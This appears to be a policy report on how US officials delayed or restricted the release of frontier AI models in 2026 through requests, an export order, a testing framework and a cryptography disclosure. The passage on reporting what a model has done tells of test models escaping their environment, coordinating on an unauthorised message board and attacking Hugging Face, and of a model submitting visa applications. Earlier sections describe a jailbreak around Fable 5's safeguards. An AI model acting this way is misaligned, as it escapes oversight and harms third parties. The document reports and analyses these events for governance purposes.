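| Date | Late April | Late June | 12 June |
| Instrument | Private objection | Request | Company-specific order |
| Reason given | Security, and a shortage of computing capacity | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos | None in the letter, apart from the legal powers |
| Cost to the firm | Expansion about five weeks late | General release up to 13 days late | Fable 5 offline worldwide for 19 days, Mythos 5 for 14 |
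| Response | Disputed one reason and kept negotiating | Agreed, but opposed making it a habit | Complied and objected publicly |
| Outcome | About 150 organisations added on 2 June | General release on 9 July | Partial release on 26 June, withdrawal on 30 June |

### More users for Mythos

Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have more than doubled the 50 or so that already had it. The White House had a new reason to worry about security, because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency was already using the model, according to The Next Web.

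The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was still discussing new users with the government. Here the government was a customer worried about its service, and Anthropic could have addressed this concern by reserving capacity for it. A firm that hears this complaint together with a warning about misuse can't easily tell which one it has to satisfy.

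On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join Project Glasswing, twice as many as it had proposed in April. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company described several weeks of prior work with the US government and others, and said that newcomers had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The total rose to about 200, compared with the 120 that the White House had opposed. The objection therefore seems to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks without making it smaller.

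Anthropic may have held back the expansion for less than five weeks. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add, then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. The total is close to the 150 that Anthropic announced, so perhaps a third of the newcomers had access while officials thought the expansion was on hold. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic revoked its access, but according to the Post, the discovery angered officials and contributed to the order of 12 June. Gizmodo points out that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning triggered the order in other accounts.

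Some foreign organisations also gained access during the same weeks. Semafor reported that three Japanese banks received Mythos after Bessent met Japan's prime minister. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access around the start of June, after euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded it. If American officials arranged the Japanese access, they objected to Anthropic choosing the new users as much as to the number of users.

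### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

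Officials gave no public reason. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's published test results were less alarming. The model found bugs in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so the company rated it below the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework.

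Accounts also differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback. Officials can block a customer only if the developer needs their approval.

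The request ended as vaguely as it began. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI announced its launch date that night, after the tests and meetings. A company that times its launch this way is treating the government's opinion as permission.

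OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. It had accepted the limited preview as the quickest route to a broad release, but complained that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. By launch day Altman was warmer, crediting a "collaborative back and forth" with officials for "many changes" and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If those changes strengthened the safeguards, the request improved the model as well as delayed it. But Altman had reason to be gracious, because the same officials would be looking at OpenAI's next model.

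### The order against Anthropic

On 11 June, two days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Bessent told Dario Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

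A source at Anthropic describes a much more abrupt request in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source says that on a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

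Both accounts may be accurate, but if Anthropic's source is right, the refusal is weak evidence of whether persuasion can work on a developer. A company that receives no details can't judge whether officials are right about a danger and can only guess how serious they are about punishing a refusal. Complying would also have been disruptive, since by Anthropic's account Fable 5 had already reached hundreds of millions of people.

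Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). But he cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown sets out. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain a product.

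Mayer Brown considers the use of both powers novel. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told industry that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, argues among other things that the order exceeds the government's legal authority.

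Few people outside the Commerce Department had to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary export licence application, by contrast, also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Officials and Anthropic still disagree about what the jailbreak could do. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that Amazon and five other companies found, and says it opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. According to the company, Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to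 write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order looks harder to justify, because Kessler told the House committee that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Officials may have believed that even strong safeguards were too weak for a model this capable, but they did not write that in the letter.

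### What changed before the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 US institutions could use the model again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline for longer, although it had more safeguards. Officials could list the users of Mythos 5 by name, which they could not do for a product on general sale.

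Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. In more than 99% of cases, it stopped the technique Amazon had found, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

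Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The dispute had begun with one flaw in Fable 5, but in a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that he reserved the right to require a licence again if the company did not keep its commitments.

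### What the order did that a request could not

Fable 5 was already in use when the order came. Within five hours of the letter, nobody could use it, although its maker had refused to withdraw it that afternoon. Officials did not need such speed with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had not launched it. A request is much easier to make before a launch, when the developer has no customers to cut off.

The export order on Fable 5 was much less precise than the arrangement for GPT-5.6, in which officials and OpenAI could discuss each customer and add more as testing went on. Officials were worried about a jailbreak that any user could type in, but export law let them restrict only foreigners. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer at an American security company could not have.

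The order also hurt people officials wanted to help. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick on 14 June that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An unnamed legal expert in the same article asked why a developer would volunteer for government testing if it believed inaccurate results could lead to such drastic action. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that the order undercut the government's programme to promote AI exports. The GPT-5.6 request also delayed defenders' access, but most of them had never had that model.

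Neither the request nor the order explained the government's reasons well. The public learned why officials worried about GPT-5.6 from anonymous sources, and why they worried about Fable 5 mostly from Anthropic and Sacks. But Lutnick had to name his legal powers, so lawyers and members of Congress had something specific to challenge once his letter leaked. OpenAI's customers had no comparable document to dispute. They also had trouble knowing whom to ask, since the request came from the White House and the order from Commerce. CNN found AI companies confused about which agency was in charge.

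### How much time the interventions gained

Holding back a release keeps a capability from the public only until a rival offers it, so a developer can give up more time than the public gains. Suppose, with invented dates, that a developer would have launched on 1 July and agrees to wait until 1 August. If a rival launches an equal model on 10 July, the request delays public access by nine days, while the developer loses 31 days of sales. If the developer had privately planned to launch on 5 July, the request delays access by only five days.

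OpenAI's 13-day wait may likewise have been a smaller concession than it appears. According to Roytburg and Nolan, the company had planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, so it might have waited almost as long without the request, although it may have planned that testing because of the request. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, five days into the preview, and some people who tried both models preferred it. The public therefore went without a model of roughly that standard for only part of the 13 days. Waiting was probably also easier for OpenAI because Fable 5, its strongest competitor, was offline when the preview began.

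The 19 days without Fable 5 are harder to assess. If Anthropic's tests were right, hackers could already get from older models anything the order kept from them, but if officials were right about the jailbreak, the order prevented access to a dangerous capability until Anthropic blocked the technique. The new classifier is an improvement either way, though a small one if the flaw was minor.

The Mythos delay mostly affected defenders, because the public had no access before or after the expansion. The organisations due to gain access included operators of power and water systems who wanted to find their own weaknesses. Keeping them out for five weeks lowered the risk of a leak, and officials who had just seen unauthorised users get in may have thought that justified the delay. It did not keep similar tools off the market, since OpenAI was offering its own security model to British banks during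 the same weeks.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restrictions just before a release do not slow the development of new models, because the developer still has the model and can use it to build the next one. A two-week hold is also short compared with the time needed for the repairs it is meant to allow, which Jamie Dimon expected to take JPMorgan a year. Such a hold is more useful if someone has a particular job to finish during it, as CAISI did with GPT-5.6.

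None of the three interventions involved developers abroad. Isaac Harris, director of the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would treat Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous but had weaker safeguards.

### Releases after the summer

In September OpenAI did much of what officials had asked for in June, and gave its own reasons. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. It released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest hacking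 abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The June request may have taught OpenAI to do this, or the company may have wanted to avoid an order like the one against Anthropic. OpenAI also had a reason of its own. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that two models OpenAI was testing over the summer were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company paused some development for two weeks. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos in April, before any official is known to have asked, so staged release was already an industry practice and officials can't claim all the credit for Astra.

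OpenAI's approach to Astra was also more precise than a list of approved customers, because it held back the dangerous abilities for longer than the rest of the model. Anthropic announced a similar division on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company offered the safeguarded Fable 5.2 to everyone and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

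### Signs of trouble

A request to hold back a model is probably failing if:

- **Users appear whom officials did not know about.** By the Post's account this happened with Mythos, and officials learned of it only when Anthropic told them.
- **The public can get the same ability elsewhere.** Officials can check this by giving the worrying task to older and foreign models, as Anthropic did after the order. They should do it before they ask.
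- **Nobody is using the time.** If no test or repair is under way, a longer hold only adds to the developer's costs.
- **Defenders wait as long as everyone else.** The hold then gives them no head start over attackers.

Critics said in June that the government was already licensing AI models without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Several signs would support that description:

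- **The developer won't launch until officials have signalled approval.** The White House's denial in July did not change the fact that OpenAI had waited for the tests and meetings to finish.
- **Officials decide on individual customers.** At that point they are making the developer's commercial choices for it.
- **Officials mention the backstop when they describe the voluntary route.** Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order.
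- **Agreement on one model brings conditions for the next.** Lutnick's withdrawal letter did this to Anthropic.
- **The request has no end date.** A developer that does not know when a hold will lapse has to ask for permission to end it.

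## Settling who is told of a new capability first

A developer's staff are the first to know what a new model can do, even if the developer holds it back. Officials and developers can arrange the order in which government testers, the firms that defend important systems, allied governments and the public find out. That order determines who has time to prepare, and in 2026 the US government increasingly asked to be the next to know after the developer.

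### What a head start is worth

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker privately, give it a fixed time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publish. This long-standing practice works because each flaw has one obvious first recipient. When a model can find thousands of flaws in many companies' products, several groups have a claim to hear about it first.

| Who learns | What they can do with the time | What can go wrong |
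|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model and strengthen its safeguards | It may play down a danger that would delay a profitable launch |
| Government testers | Check the developer's results and protect state systems | Spy agencies may exploit flaws instead of reporting them |
| Defenders, such as software makers, banks and utilities | Repair their systems | Each new user is another place for a leak, and firms outside the group fall behind |
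| Allies | Protect systems that run the same software | More governments can leak or exploit what they learn |
| Public | Check the claims and take precautions | Attackers learn at the same moment |

Leaks limit how many organisations officials can tell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a 1% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 it is about 39%, and with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing since June, it is about 87%. Adding organisations is therefore worthwhile only if the new ones can repair a lot before a leak becomes likely.

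A developer can tell an organisation about a capability without giving it the model. A water company mainly needs to know that attacks are becoming easier, and then to receive repaired software. The maker of that software needs details of the flaws in its own products, but not in anyone else's. Anthropic made a similar distinction in April, when it announced Mythos publicly but let only chosen organisations use it.

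Officials have good reasons to want access before defenders do. They can check a developer's claims, and they run classified systems that no private firm can repair. But governments do not maintain the browsers and operating systems that most people use, and the companies that do cannot use a model to look for flaws until they have access to it. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Giving only officials access at first would leave these companies less of that time to find and fix flaws.

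### Testing by CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements that let it see models before the public does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

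A developer often gives CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do rather than how reliably it refuses. Staff from other agencies may take part, sometimes in classified settings, and a group of experts from across the government gives regular feedback. CAISI can test the model again after release. NIST presents the results as a basis for "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a launch. Sharing a model without safeguards also creates a security risk, because that is the version attackers would most like to steal.

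CAISI used to publish some of its findings. On 1 May it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. The Journal attributed the order to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

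Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He supported the National Security Agency's work on serious threats, but argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The halt also affected what people could learn about American models. During the dispute over Fable 5, the public heard CAISI's favourable view of the model's safeguards from Anthropic, which stood to gain from it.

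### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of his order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. He called off the signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

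The draft President Trump rejected already ruled out mandatory licensing, and the order he signed 12 days later was nearly identical. The main change was to shorten the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that David Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

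The White House order sets out the following sequence:

1. Several agencies design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
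4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.
5. The developer releases the model more widely. Trump set no minimum time between steps 4 and 5.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the signed order, like the draft, does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the threshold is classified, so a developer may have to discuss a model with officials to find out whether it qualifies. Officials will therefore hear about some models that do not qualify.

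Whether 30 days is long depends on how soon others will have the same capability. If Dario Amodei was right in May that rivals were about three months behind Anthropic, 30 days of government access takes up a third of the time defenders have before a rival's model appears, and the 90 days in the earlier draft could have taken up all of it. He thought Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, and 30 days is between a sixth and a twelfth of that time. Because 30 days is a maximum, the government can avoid most of this delay by finishing its tests early.

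Trump also told agencies to help defenders who were missing from the April bank meeting get access to covered models where appropriate, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The White House launched the clearinghouse for software flaws on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle without identifying the participating companies or their terms, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the non-profit's lawsuit. The clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about threats. That shield lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A company that fears a lawsuit over what it discloses may not share a flaw at all, whatever its place in the sequence.

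Trump did not mention allied governments in the order. Officials had 60 days to write the framework that would determine whether an allied government could count as a trusted partner.

### The August framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House did not plan to show it to anyone outside the process. The June order had classified the test of hacking ability and its threshold, but not the framework. The official told Axios that the government had no reason to "broadcast" something to everyone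 just because it was unclassified.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the framework private, because an adversary who knew exactly what the government checks, and how it protects the models it borrows, would know where to look for gaps. But the framework is also supposed to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners, and publishing those terms would reveal much less about the tests. In a letter of 9 September, groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions but asked for the rest. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Those companies could plan their launches around terms that start-ups hadn't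 seen.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and seems to have remained so since. In mid-September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. These revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that members of Congress were still asking for it.

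On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of 30 further records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office cited three Freedom of Information Act exemptions, which cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The claim that some of the material is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless only parts of the document are classified or officials classified it later. The refusal came despite the government's September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The section "Who answers for an informal request" discusses the wider argument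 about unpublished arrangements.

### Britain's place in the queue

The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official added, and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

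Anthropic seems to have agreed. It offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, not to the institute, and said it was working with the US government to reach international partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the request. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have Mythos 5.1.

The inequality from "Judging whether a request will be obeyed" suggests why London could do little about it. The institute's access to models had always been voluntary, so a developer that refused it risked some goodwill, while one that refused Washington had to consider the order of 12 June against Anthropic. When two governments make incompatible requests, a firm will usually favour the one with more power to enforce its request.

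The institute lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Testing a model after release still helps its users, but testing it earlier lets the developer correct the safeguards before anyone depends on the model. Washington may also lose, because a second team of testers can find dangers that the first one missed, and Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The US could still go first and reduce this loss by giving the institute a fixed date for access, such as the day the 30 days end.

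The American argument for being told first is strongest when the new model exposes flaws in systems that only the US government can repair. It is weaker for ordinary software, because British hospitals and banks run many of the same programs as American ones, and an attacker who gets into one can often use the same method on the others. Andrew Bailey made this point about banks in the spring. It remains unclear whether the unpublished framework forbids developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

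### Reporting what a model has done

The June order covers access to models that are about to be released, but not the reporting of what a model has already done. Some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 came from models that companies were still testing. In October Trump's new Super Intelligence task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. The instruction came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Gold calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

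Reports to officials will teach other developers little unless somebody passes the lessons on. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers after escaping from their test environment. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own account the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Other developers could use these published details to check their own test environments. Protect Democracy contrasts this disclosure, made within about six weeks, with the government's silence about its framework.

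The victim of an incident may need time to close the hole that the model used, so immediate publication would not suit every case. A sensible order would be to tell the victim first, then the government and other developers, and the public once the hole is closed.

Firms also need to know what to report. A model that breaks into another company clearly qualifies, but one that cheats on an internal test may not, and officials cannot compare reports from companies that draw the line differently. Developers may also be tempted to define rogue behaviour narrowly, because Anthropic's disclosure of its additional Mythos users reportedly contributed to the June order against it. Officials would probably hear more if they promised not to use a report made promptly as grounds for a restriction, unless the danger was continuing.

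### The cryptography disclosure of December

The year's most serious test of an informal channel began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately while testing unreleased models, discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. Before announcing this on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public.

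The June order did not require either company to report such a discovery, and the October instruction, as Gold describes it, covered misbehaving models. Yet both companies, though fierce competitors, told the government before the public. This supports the use of informal channels, because a rule written in 2025 might well not have anticipated flaws of this kind, and a formal procedure could have exposed the details to many more people. It is weaker evidence that officials changed the companies' behaviour. Researchers who find a serious flaw normally warn those affected before they publish, so both companies might have done much the same without a relationship with Washington. Officials probably had the most influence over the wording and timing of the announcement.

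Secrecy also did less harm here than it would have with an ordinary software flaw, which a software maker cannot repair without knowing what is wrong. NIST had already published post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies report that the new weaknesses do not affect these methods. An organisation can switch to them without learning how the older methods fail. Both companies are bringing forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

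A bank with hundreds of systems still has to decide which to move to new encryption first, and without the names of the affected algorithms it has to guess. Anthropic, OpenAI and any officials who know the details do not have to guess. The NSA is an awkward first recipient of those details because it both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones. New encryption protects future messages but not those an eavesdropper has already recorded, so an agency that learned of a weakness early could use it on its archives even while urging everyone to switch. The NSA did publicly urge a rapid switch, which is some evidence that it put defence ahead of keeping the weaknesses to itself.

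The government's announcements on 2 December conflicted. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, stated that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, a separate NSA notice described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information secret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and that by 5 December officials and the companies were coordinating statements to calm them. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns what, rose by about 3% that day and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Anyone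 who knew the details beforehand had information that could move prices, and the public has no list of those people.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent, but readers, including cryptographers who had not seen the findings, had no independent way to test that reassurance.

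Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish them without helping attackers. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack easily, because it recovers keys in a few hours when run against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that even a computer-verified proof helps only if human experts confirm that it proves the right statement.

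This suggests a compromise for findings too dangerous to publish. If a weakness lets someone forge signatures in practice, an independent expert could choose a message and a key, and the company could return a forged signature without revealing the method. If the attack is too slow to run, which would fit the companies' assurance that there is no immediate danger, a few cleared cryptographers from outside the government could review the method instead.

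Withholding the methods will not protect anyone indefinitely. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A foreign laboratory that found weaknesses might tell its own government first, or tell no one.

Officials who expect another such report could settle several points with developers in advance. One agency should speak for the government, so that two notices on the same day do not contradict each other. Organisations that must replace their systems should hear in confidence which to replace first. The companies could also set a date for publishing their methods, perhaps once most critical systems have switched. They gave no date in December, and until they publish, cryptographers cannot check whether the weaknesses extend further than the two companies and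 the government believe.

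## Turning requests into pledges and checking that they are kept

Officials did not publish their June request to OpenAI or their August framework for early access, so outsiders had little to compare with the developers' conduct. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the framework's secrecy. A published pledge gives everyone the text. A chief executive who signs a pledge in front of cameras also risks more damage to their reputation by breaking it than one who made a promise over the telephone.

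Officials can also use a pledge to get rival developers to commit together. No developer wants to be the first to hold back, for the reasons given in "Judging whether a request will be obeyed". If rivals sign on the same day, none has to go first. Each can still break its promise later, but the others are more likely to notice if the promise is specific.

Getting every developer to sign a pledge usually means weakening its wording. Suppose officials want six developers to let outside testers examine every new model before release, and the longest examinations they would accept are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 days. All six will sign only if officials ask for no more than 2 days, for a total of 12 days of testing. If officials ask for 6 days, the two most reluctant developers stay out, but the other four provide 24 days in total. The weaker pledge may still be better if the two reluctant developers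 are the dangerous ones, but it achieves nothing if all six were already allowing 2 days.

Even a strict pledge lacks much of what makes a rule work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what a firm does, a competent body can make the firm justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Publishing a pledge helps with only the first. Rost compared six ways of governing AI, from court sentencing tools to the EU's AI Act, and rated voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

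### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary AI commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

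The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so a developer that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the signer's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 signers. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

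The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. If they are right, the first group would have earned part of its higher score without signing.

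Wang and colleagues did not try to measure how much the pledge changed anyone's conduct. They recommended that signers publish a report after about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they had changed anything.

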